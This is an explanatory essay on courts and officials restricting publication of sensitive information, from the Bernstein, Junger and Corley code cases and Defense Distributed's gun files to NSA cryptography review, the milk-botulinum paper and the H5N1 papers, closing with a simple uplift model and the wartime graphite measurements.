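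Bernstein is not a binding precedent, although people often cite it as one. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger taught computer law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export the programs in it electronically. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers exchange ideas in it. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which musicians can read although most people cannot.

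The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for a trial judge to apply intermediate scrutiny, without ruling that Junger could publish. Intermediate scrutiny is a test for rules that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message. The government has to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". A publisher whose material is already widely available could argue that restricting one more copy will reduce the harm very little. But this argument is available only if the First Amendment covers the code. Otherwise, the government usually needs only a rational basis for its law and doesn't have to prove that the restriction works.

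### The DVD program that was everywhere

In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and two people he had met online produced DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The program spread quickly, and Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine 2600, posted it on the magazine's website. Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans distributing tools for bypassing copy protection.

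DeCSS was widely available online by the time of the trial, and Corley argued that an injunction against him would be futile. Judge Lewis Kaplan admitted that this troubled him but issued the order anyway. He reasoned that if wide copying defeated an injunction, anyone who feared one would have an incentive to get as many other people as possible to break the law first. This is a good answer to a defendant who has encouraged the copying, as Corley had by linking to other sites that offered the program, but a weak one to someone who publishes later and had nothing to do with the earlier copies. Because Kaplan's reasoning concerns incentives, it can also justify an injunction that protects nobody.

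The Second Circuit upheld the lower court's ruling in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001). It agreed that code is speech when it conveys information to a programmer, and did not limit this to source code. But it applied intermediate scrutiny and held that Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs. The judges compared the program to a skeleton key. They also said that a person's commands to a computer are never protected speech.

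A California court reached the opposite result on the same program. The association that licensed the DVD system had sued Andrew Bunner, who had also posted DeCSS, for revealing a trade secret. In 2004 an appeal court in DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner threw out the preliminary injunction against him, because by the time the judge granted it, the program had spread so widely that there was probably no secret left. Trade secret law protects only secrets, so this copying was nearly a complete defence for Bunner, although it had not helped Corley.

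### Gun files after they had spread

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas and founder of the company Defense Distributed, posted files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. The press reported about 100,000 downloads in two days. The State Department then asked him by letter to take the files down while it decided whether they were technical data under the arms export rules. He complied, but other sites already had copies. The department took two years to decide, and did so only after the company had sued.

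The government argued that posting the files online exported them because foreigners could download them, according to *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dep't of State* by the Cato Institute, which supported the company. In September 2016 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit refused, by two to one, to let the company publish while the lawsuit continued. It did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the files. The majority compared the possible mistakes, much as Judge Warren had in 1979. Wrongly blocking publication would temporarily deprive the company of its rights, while wrongly allowing it would leave the files online essentially forever.

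That reasoning holds for the new files the company wanted to post, but it is much weaker for the Liberator files, which would stay online forever whatever the court did. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the State Department had imposed a prior restraint by stretching the word "export".

In November 2017 the government was still defending the restriction and urged the Supreme Court not to hear the company's appeal (Wall, Shumate and colleagues, 2017, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*). The Court declined to hear it in January 2018. By the end of June the State Department had settled, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay about $40,000 towards its legal costs.

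A group of states sued to block the settlement, and on 31 July 2018 Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle granted a temporary restraining order. By then the files had been back on the company's website for a few days. The defendants told him that the files had been circulating since 2013 and that there was nothing left to protect.

Lasnik gave the most direct answer of any judge in the litigation in his preliminary injunction that August. He reasoned that the company could still cause harm by posting a file on its own site, even if a skilled user might find it in some remote corner of the internet. On this reasoning, determined people could already get the files, but posting them makes a difference to people who would print a gun only if it were easy. For a cheap plastic pistol, that group might include teenagers and people who could not pass a background check. For a hydrogen bomb, it probably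 includes nobody, because a government willing to spend billions on the weapon would also be willing to search a library.

Lasnik had no evidence of how many such people there were, but he did not strictly need it, because his ruling rested on administrative law. In November 2019 he set aside the permission to publish because the department had reversed itself without properly explaining why its earlier fears no longer applied. The government then transferred control of most of these files to the Commerce Department, whose rules can still require a licence to post certain ready-to-print gun files. A second judge blocked the transfer of the files, but the Ninth Circuit reversed him in April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

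### New Jersey's law and the ruling of February 2026

New Jersey acted separately in July 2018, when its attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for use by the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute to an unlicensed person in New Jersey any "digital instructions", in the form of a digital model, that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its components. The law covers giving, mailing and displaying as well as selling. It has no exception for files that are already public, and it applies regardless of the distributor's intent. The company resumed publishing online in 2020, but screens out New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence.

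The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law, but the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against them on 12 February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not do so automatically. People who claim its protection must show that the law burdens a particular use of the code that expresses or communicates ideas.

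Krause rejected Junger's comparison of code to a musical score. She wrote that playing or composing music is always expressive, but code can perform a task without communicating anything. She borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach someone how to do it, but is still not protected speech. She also denied that all "information" is speech, citing decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products more like a compass than a book.

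A court has to look at the facts of each case, and Krause listed five considerations:

1. The technical nature of the code, for instance whether it is source code or object code.
2. How the writer or user interacts with it in practice.
3. Who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine.
4. The purpose for which it operates.
5. What it communicates, if anything.

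She did not apply these to the gun files, because the company had not told the court enough about them. In its complaint, the company listed various formats without saying which ones could program a printer. Some files, such as text documents about federal gun legislation, were plainly outside New Jersey's law. The company claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but it gave no details and refused the trial judge's offer to let it add them. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal.

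So the court did not hold that gun files are unprotected, and it did not decide whether New Jersey's law would survive if they are protected. Everytown, a gun-control group that had supported New Jersey in the case, claimed more than this in Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), writing that the court had confirmed that the Constitution does not prevent states from restricting files designed for unlicensed gun-making. Its prediction of how the five considerations would apply to a file that goes straight into a printer is better supported, since such a file communicates little to its user beyond the gun. A design file that engineers open, study and alter is a harder case, and Krause acknowledged that neither kind of file fits neatly into the old division between source and object code.

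Wilson told Courthouse News that his company had described what its files did, and he called the ruling "a purposeful evasion of the question". The court did avoid the hardest issue, but the company had made that easy by declining to amend its complaint.

The files' availability elsewhere played no part in the ruling. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, say that the company's publications led to millions of downloads. That would strongly help the company under intermediate scrutiny, because New Jersey would have to explain what it gains by keeping one website's copy from its residents when so many others exist. But under the Third Circuit's approach, a court reaches that question only after the publisher has shown that the files are expressive.

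### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and on 10 August 2026 the company and the foundation asked the Supreme Court to take it. Their first question is about the transfer of the case between courts, not about code. The lawsuit began in Texas, where a judge transferred the claims against New Jersey's attorney general to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit held the transfer unlawful and had the Texas court ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court refused, and the Third Circuit upheld the refusal.

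Their second question is when the First Amendment covers code that communicates something. Courts first treat incitement and threats as speech, then ask whether the government may punish them. Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit should have treated code the same way, considering its function only at the second stage. They also object that publishers must now supply something like expert testimony in their first court filing. The files "do not self-execute", they write, since making a gun requires more software, equipment and human judgement. According to the petition, the Third Circuit is the first federal appeals court to depart from a consensus that had lasted a quarter of a century, and a trial judge in Florida adopted its five considerations within about two weeks.

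Krause does disagree with Junger, and rejected its reasoning by name. But the wider consensus is weaker than the petition suggests. Bernstein relied on evidence of how cryptographers actually used their code, and Corley left some communication through code without any First Amendment protection.

New Jersey's attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, has defended the restriction as keeping untraceable guns from felons and domestic abusers who could not pass a background check. Everytown Law adds that distributors design gun files mainly or solely to let people make guns, whatever the files may express. The ruling's supporters also have a more technical argument against review. One of the two faults Krause found in the complaint was that it did not identify which files New Jersey's law covered. The company might still lose on that ground even if the Supreme Court adopted Junger's rule in full,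 which makes this an awkward case for settling how the Constitution treats code.

New Jersey at first waived its right to file a response. The Supreme Court asked for one on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), number 26-184. As of 2 December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

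## What has happened when officials asked scientists to withhold results?

Officials who tried to control encryption code and gun files had to defend those controls in court. In three disputes over research on encryption, poisoned milk and bird flu, officials relied more on persuasion. They used requests, warnings, grant conditions, a patent secrecy order and an export licence, and no judge ordered a scientist to withhold a paper. Almost all of the disputed research eventually came out, some of it after changes.

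### A warning about encryption

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. They had not seen any classified material, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history it released in 2009. The agency had no equivalent of the born secret doctrine to support that view.

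In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to the institute, which had published Hellman's papers and was organising a symposium where his group would speak. Meyer warned that publishing and presenting such work might break the arms export rules. He gave only his home address, but he turned out to be an NSA employee, as Wallerstein relates in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

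The engineers went ahead with the session on 10 October 1977 at Cornell University, which featured work by Hellman and two of his students, according to Stanford CIS. Faculty advisers presented some of the students' papers so that the universities would back them if there was legal trouble, but the government took no action.

The government's own lawyers soon decided that Meyer's legal theory was mostly wrong. In May 1978 the Justice Department told the President's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. The department thought that requiring scientists to submit papers for review might be lawful if the rules had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion, and the government kept it private until a House subcommittee put it on the record in February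 1980. For nearly two years, researchers therefore had no way of knowing that the Justice Department considered the threat against them largely empty.

Diffie and Hellman were outsiders who had derived public-key cryptography themselves, so they did not have to argue that outsiders could. In 1997 the British codebreaking agency GCHQ revealed that its mathematicians had secretly found the same idea in the early 1970s. Two groups had reached it independently within a few years, which is good evidence for the claim that others will soon find a withheld result anyway. But a few years of lead time can be valuable to an agency that reads foreign governments' messages.

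The NSA also feared a different kind of harm from that posed by a weapon design. In 1980, a U.S. congressional committee reported concerns that foreign governments might learn their codes were weak and replace them, and that academics might publish principles similar to those behind American codes. The first concern could remain valid even if the mathematics was shown to be already public, because a government might have the relevant papers in its libraries and not realise that they applied to its own machines.

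### George Davida's invention

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later he received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act, which barred him from disclosing the invention's principles to anyone except federal agents. The notice did not include the reason for the order, its duration or instructions for appealing.

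In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (July 1978), Bremer thought prior publication was probably the most common ground for asking the government to lift a secrecy order like the one on Davida's application. But nobody used it for Davida. According to Bremer, the university's administrators had apparently used their contacts to get the order lifted in June. That October, the NSA also had the order on the telephone scrambler lifted, explaining that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived" (quoted in Reason's *Data Privacy*). Neither reversal required the agency to say what was new in the invention or what foreign governments already knew.

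The House committee called the secrecy order against Davida unjustified and refused to excuse it as a well-meaning mistake by middle management. Inman told Congress that a board of senior NSA staff now had to approve any request for such an order. By then the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them for inventions more than forty years old.

### Review by consent

The NSA also tried to influence research before anyone had results to publish. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF officials replied that they had looked into this nearly two years earlier and found no such directive covering research. They agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals, but kept the funding decisions for themselves.

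In 1980 Inman told the foundation that publishing the likely results of two proposed projects would seriously harm national security. The applicants were Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had helped invent a widely used public-key system. The foundation funded Adleman on the condition that he let it review any results that might need classifying and wait up to sixty days before publishing them. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to the same wording in his grant and negotiated a change. MIT thought the condition unnecessary because it already included the NSA when it sent its cryptography papers to other experts for comment.

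Meanwhile, the American Council on Education had set up the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, and in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency would explain any proposed cuts as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, but could ignore both the NSA's proposals and the committee's advice. The NSA's director would choose two of the committee's members and the President's science adviser would choose three.

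Davida, the group's only dissenter, argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that could be applied directly to working systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. The House committee had a more basic worry, that the group's outside members had accepted "on faith" that academic cryptography threatened national security. They had no security clearances, so they could not check the NSA's claims themselves, and by September 1980 nobody had shown them the Justice Department's opinion that the existing export controls were partly unconstitutional.

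By 1982, according to Wallerstein, about 46 papers had gone through the system. The NSA had concerns about two of them and resolved both cases to the authors' satisfaction. However, the count covers only papers that authors chose to submit, and those who expected trouble could choose not to submit. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through. A law review note, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged that the system had failed and called for legislation.

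Wallerstein doubted that the model would suit other sciences. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself, so its reviewers could tell which papers mattered, and few papers caused a problem. Biology has far more researchers and papers, and no single agency has comparable expertise across the field.

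### The milk paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a potent poison, in the American milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper on 25 May but postponed it after Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, wrote to the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts.

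Simonson called the research a "roadmap for terrorists", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. He objected to its detail about weak points in the supply chain and the dose of toxin, HealthDay reported in *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*. No order prevented the Academy from publishing. Wein described the danger in a New York Times opinion article on 30 May, while his paper was on hold.

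After several weeks of talks with officials, the journal published the paper on 28 June. Check reported in *Bioterror paper gets online* (2005) that the journal made no substantive changes. In an accompanying editorial explaining the decision, *Modeling attacks on the food supply*, Alberts argued that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about the minimum dose, and that any other important information in it was "already immediately available" to anyone with web access, in a passage quoted in Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*.

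Alberts may have been right about every fact and still not have answered Simonson, because a guide assembled from public facts can be useful. Wein and Liu had combined the scattered facts in a model that showed where the supply was vulnerable and which precautions would help most. It is also awkward for a scientific journal to claim that a paper contains nothing new, since novelty is normally a reason for publishing it. Alberts could reply that the new part was the analysis of defences, which would help health officials more than terrorists. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on who benefits from the new material, and finding the old material online doesn't settle that question.

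The health department did not change its mind. Its spokesman, Marc Wolfson, said that if the consequences were dire, the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with them. This was a fair complaint about who bore the risk. But the department also had its own interest in withholding the paper, which recommended making the voluntary safety guidelines of the Food and Drug Administration, part of the department, compulsory. Withholding it would have kept terrorists from learning about the weaknesses, but it would also have spared the department some public pressure to fix them.

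Nobody is known to have carried out the attack that Wein and Liu modelled. That is only weak evidence that publication was harmless, because such attacks are extremely rare anyway.

### Two bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. That September Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had done similar work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature.

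The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent panel that advises the American government, reviewed both manuscripts that autumn and advised the journals to publish them without details that would let someone directly misuse the research. The advice was not binding (CIDRAP News, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*), but the NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back.

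The reconstructability defence was weaker here than in the milk case. The board's *Findings and Recommendations* (NSABB, 2012) states that scientists had not previously known whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals. Both teams had used well-known techniques, so a competent laboratory might have done the work unaided, but it would have started without knowing that success was possible. Fouchier's talk in Malta removed that uncertainty before the board saw either manuscript. The board wanted the world to know that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, and its proposed cuts would have left that finding in. To warn health officials, it accepted that the finding would give some help to anyone trying to make such a virus.

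Fouchier argued instead that terrorists had much easier and probably more effective options than altering bird flu, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. If so, the papers would make little difference to a terrorist choosing between weapons. His argument does not address the concern that another laboratory might repeat the work and release the virus by accident.

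### The reversal

The World Health Organization held a meeting about the research in February 2012. The two scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at the meeting, then revised their manuscripts. The American board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned both scientists and heard a classified security briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarifications.

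The majority no longer thought that the papers would allow misuse in the near term. To them, neither team's altered virus appeared both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also saw more benefit in publication than before, because new evidence about the virus in the wild suggested that the results could help health officials recognise dangerous strains. They feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding information those countries needed to protect their people.

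The six dissenters thought the altered virus in Fouchier's manuscript appeared to be as dangerous as the natural one, and that the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". In February, the Dutch Ministry of Health had similarly told parliament that researchers had shown it was relatively easy to make such changes while the virus remained highly pathogenic. The dissenters also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain quickly enough to stop it spreading.

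The main disagreement was over what the experiments had produced, and the availability of the techniques did little to resolve it. Outsiders could not properly weigh the two interpretations because some of the evidence was unpublished or classified. The majority still accepted withholding in principle, and insisted that Fouchier's paper leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air.

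On 20 April 2012, the NIH accepted the advice to publish the H5N1 studies, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

### Who would have received the full version?

The original plan, described in National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, was to publish shortened papers and give the complete ones to selected scientists. Someone would have had to choose those scientists, check that they were trustworthy and stop them from passing on the details, but the government had no system for this. In March 2012 the advisory board called urgently for one and noted that many of the difficulties were legal.

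Health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating in birds were among the people with the best claim to the details. Fouchier wanted them to act aggressively if they found the same changes in the wild. Limiting the details to a short list of recipients would therefore have excluded people who might stop a pandemic, but a longer list would have made a leak more likely. A list controlled by the US government would also have been hard to defend abroad, because one of the laboratories was Dutch and the countries most at risk would have had to ask the US for research about their own outbreaks.

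Export law made selective sharing even harder, because the exclusion for published material would not have covered the withheld details. The board would therefore have had great trouble giving them to anyone abroad. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, a later article on another virus, argued that American export controls would have kept the withheld H5N1 results from foreign health agencies working through the World Health Organization. Publishing the papers in full avoided this problem.

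Redaction works better when nobody outside the government needs the removed part. Leslie Groves could remove the section on bomb design from the Pennsylvania physicists' book in 1946 because the scientists building bombs for the government already had the information. The flu researchers, by contrast, were writing for readers around the world who needed to see the results to use them.

### The Dutch export licence

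The Dutch government had its own doubts about Fouchier's paper. Officials saw export licensing as their only tool to stop it, according to slides in the archive of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). They argued that European rules required him to get a licence before sending the manuscript to *Science* in the United States. Fouchier at first planned to publish without one, which could have led to up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He eventually applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April 2012.

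Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then challenged the requirement in court. The rules excluded basic scientific research, and Fouchier said that his work qualified. But he had also described it as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines, which sounded more practical. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), thought Fouchier's position was not very coherent. The difficulty lies partly in the rule, since a scientist who wants to understand how a virus spreads usually hopes to stop it too.

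On 20 September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government, relying partly on international commitments to stop the spread of weapons. In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling, holding that Erasmus had no case to bring because it had already received the licence it asked for. The judges did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government was entitled to demand a licence.

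The government claimed that the litigation had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen thought that scientists would still have to apply for a licence in similar cases, and that anyone who objected would have to sue before applying or after being refused. A lawsuit could take years, whereas Fouchier got his licence within weeks of the American board's decision. Most researchers would probably choose to apply, and once they had a licence they could no longer get a court to decide whether they had needed it.

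The court rulings also left it unclear whether a Dutch scientist could avoid the export rule by publishing in a Dutch journal. This would not formally be an export from Europe, but foreigners could read the journal online within minutes. Conference talks raised a similar problem. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details while the matter was pending, but he had already announced his first results at a conference in Malta.

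### Controlling the research instead of the paper

Both governments had become involved late. Fouchier had applied for NIH money four or five years before his announcement, and his laboratory had already gone through safety and security checks. The American board concluded that officials should identify dangerous research before scientists had a manuscript ready to publish.

The American government issued a policy just before the board's March 2012 meeting that covered research it funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Agencies were to review the risks and agree on precautions with the researchers. If precautions were not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop paying for it. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

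On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace the new policy within 120 days. The order also directed agencies to end funding in countries such as China for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible with serious consequences for society. Agencies were to suspend similar federally funded work elsewhere until the replacement was ready. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The White House missed its September deadline for the replacement.

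The order controls experiments mainly through their funding. It created neither a procedure for withholding a finished paper nor the system for selective sharing that the board had requested in 2012. If an agency never funds a dangerous experiment, nobody has to decide who may read the results, but a funding rule depends on someone recognising the danger in advance. Van der Bruggen said that Fouchier's team was surprised by its success, although the team had set out to learn whether the virus could spread this way. An agency surprised by a less predictable result will have to ask the authors to withhold it, try to classify it or look for an applicable export rule.

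## How much does a publication add when its parts are already public?

Much of the information in the milk paper was already on the web, but Bruce Alberts and the health department still disagreed about whether the paper would help terrorists. Settling such a dispute requires estimating who might attempt the harm and how much the publication would change each one's chance of success.

### Adding up the actors

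For a set of possible wrongdoers, uplift by a given date T is a sum:

U(T) = Σ aᵢ × [pᵢ(T) − qᵢ(T)]

Here aᵢ is the chance that actor i tries, pᵢ(T) is that actor's chance of succeeding by date T with the publication, and qᵢ(T) is the chance without it. The total is the expected number of extra successes by that date.

Take an article on a weapon design and three actors who might use it. All the figures are invented.

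| Actor | Chance of trying | Success within ten years without the article | Success within ten years with it | Contribution to uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major state | 90% | 97% | 98% | 0.009 |
| Medium-size state | 40% | 20% | 35% | 0.060 |
| Lone amateur | 50% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.00005 |

The total is about 0.07, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from the medium-size state. The publisher could truthfully say that experts could derive the article's content. The major state's experts almost certainly would, and even the medium-size state has a one-in-five chance of succeeding without the article. The article still provides uplift because the medium-size state would probably fail without it.

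Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, called this middle range a "Goldilocks zone". Groups in it can apply a piece of knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Which groups fall in the zone depends on the type of information. A scientific insight helps strong groups that would have fallen just short of it on their own, while finished code helps weaker groups, because strong groups could have written the code from the paper.

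Shevlane and Dafoe were writing after OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early text-generating model, in 2019. Two master's students at Brown University had replicated the model to demonstrate that withholding it was futile. Their work was good evidence that able computer science students could replicate the model, but much weaker evidence that other people who might misuse it could. Shevlane and Dafoe argued for considering the whole population of wrongdoers, not just the most capable. In the example above, a thousand amateurs would together contribute 0.05, nearly as much as the medium-size state. Counting amateurs matters for gun files, which many people could use, but hardly for hydrogen bombs, which an amateur has practically no chance of building.

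The choice of date can also change the answer. Over forty years, the medium-size state's chance might be 70% without the article and 72% with it, which would cut that state's contribution from 0.06 to 0.008. Judge Warren's finding that Morland's article could materially reduce the time some countries needed concerned the earlier date. People who argue that others will soon find the material anyway are claiming that the article will soon make as little difference as it does at the later date.

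The formula assumes that the publication doesn't change anyone's wish to try, but Hans Bethe worried in 1979 that it might. If the article also raised the medium-size state's chance of trying from 40% to 50%, its contribution would be 0.5 × 0.35 − 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.095. A fuller calculation would weight each success by the harm it does and subtract the harm that defenders could prevent by reading the same article.

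Shevlane and Dafoe used the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that an attacker would acquire even without the publication. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from other attackers, or read it in someone else's later paper. They thought researchers should disregard that last possibility and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each researcher can justify publishing on the grounds that someone else will, and everybody publishes. This is sensible advice for a profession or a government writing a general rule, but it is less helpful to a judge deciding whether to stop one magazine from publishing, because the order would leave other authors free to publish.

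### Six pieces in six places

Suppose a design depends on six published pieces of information, and a reader has to recognise each one as relevant. If the reader has a 0.7 chance with each piece, and the chances are independent, the chance of recognising all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. About seven readers in eight would therefore fail to assemble the whole design, even though every piece is public and fairly easy to recognise. If the chance for each piece were 0.95, the chance of recognising all six would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

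The independence assumption leaves out differences between readers. Someone who recognises one piece is more likely to recognise the others. If half the readers have a 0.95 chance of recognising each piece and the other half have a 0.45 chance, the average is still 0.7, but about 37% of readers now assemble all six, and nearly all of them belong to the skilled half. A team also does better than an individual. Two people who each miss 30% of the pieces independently will together catch 91% of them, and their chance of catching all six is about 57%. Ray Kidder made a version of this point when he told Bethe that a serious government would have a competent team search the literature.

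Readers also have to reject misleading pieces, such as the conflicting encyclopaedia drawings that Morland found, and join the right ones correctly. If only half of those who have all six pieces can join them, the 12% falls to 6%.

A search tool or an AI system can greatly increase a reader's chance of assembling all the pieces, because it raises the chance of getting each one. If a tool raises the chance for each piece from 0.7 to 0.95, the chance of complete assembly rises from 12% to 74%. For a weaker reader, raising the chance for each piece from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the chance of complete assembly from less than 0.1% to 12%.

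Better tools weaken the case for suppressing compilations, at least against people who have those tools, but strengthen the case for suppressing a piece that isn't yet public. An article that compiles all six pieces raises the first reader's chance of having them all by up to 88 percentage points without the tool, but by only about 26 with it. If five pieces are public and nobody outside the government can get the sixth, publishing it raises the reader's chance from zero to 12% without the tool and from zero to 74% with it. The last piece is about six times as valuable to a hostile reader who has the tool, because the other five are easy to find.

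AI agents, which are language models that can search and take other steps on their own, already do some of this assembling. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of an agent that identifies somebody from a partly masked screenshot, a remark about food near a campus and a conference's public list of accepted papers. The resulting profile exists in no single source. Personal details are easier to combine than the parts of a weapon design, because a name or a place usually links them. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes models that reason less well when irrelevant documents separate the facts they need or when the facts come in an unhelpful order. *When Thoughts Meet Facts* (2025) argues that giving a model more documents does not guarantee better reasoning.

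People who assemble information this way may also reveal what they are doing through their searches. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) considers agents that search the web while working with a company's private files. Each query may look innocent, but an observer who sees only the queries can combine them to learn what the company wanted to hide. In the same way, a search company might notice that somebody was collecting the six pieces, though only if that person used its service and someone was watching the queries.

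### The graphite measurements

Physicists tried to withhold nuclear research before any government made them. In March 1939, groups in Paris and New York independently found that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, which made a chain reaction conceivable. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing such results. When the Paris group published first, Enrico Fermi felt there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released in each split, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

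The French refused to join, partly because they believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question and expected others to publish if they did not. They were right that others would find the result, but Weart found that only the New York group was then doing a similar experiment, and that group was proposing the secrecy and had offered to wait. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, publication continued freely for about another year, apart from a few papers that authors withheld voluntarily.

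One result that stayed unpublished concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Weart reports that Fermi and Herbert Anderson found in the spring of 1940 that carbon would work. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured the best German graphite and concluded that carbon was hardly suitable. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce, and never got a reactor working. In the usual telling, Bothe made a mistake that an American paper would have corrected, so keeping one number secret helped deny Hitler a reactor.

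Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reanalysed the wartime measurements and doubt this account. Physicists in both countries had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption figures wrong by roughly 20%. The German graphite was also worse, because it contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite Fermi's group had considered. The Americans could make theirs from an unusually pure petroleum coke, while German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. On this view, Bothe was right that the graphite Germany could make was impractical, and reading Fermi's results would not have helped him get purer coke.

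The American result was also less settled than usually described. According to a summary by EPJ, which published the final version of the reanalysis, equally unfavourable results from tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi as well.

Germany's own reports contained most of the answer. A few months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen measured the boron in the same type of graphite. Park and colleagues calculate that if Bothe had known this, and had averaged two measurements of carbon's scattering instead of relying on the lower one, he would have reached almost exactly the figure the Americans used for pure carbon. Apparently he never learned directly of Hanle's result, although the army had distributed reports among the programme's scientists. The case shows that a competent group can fail to combine results it already has.

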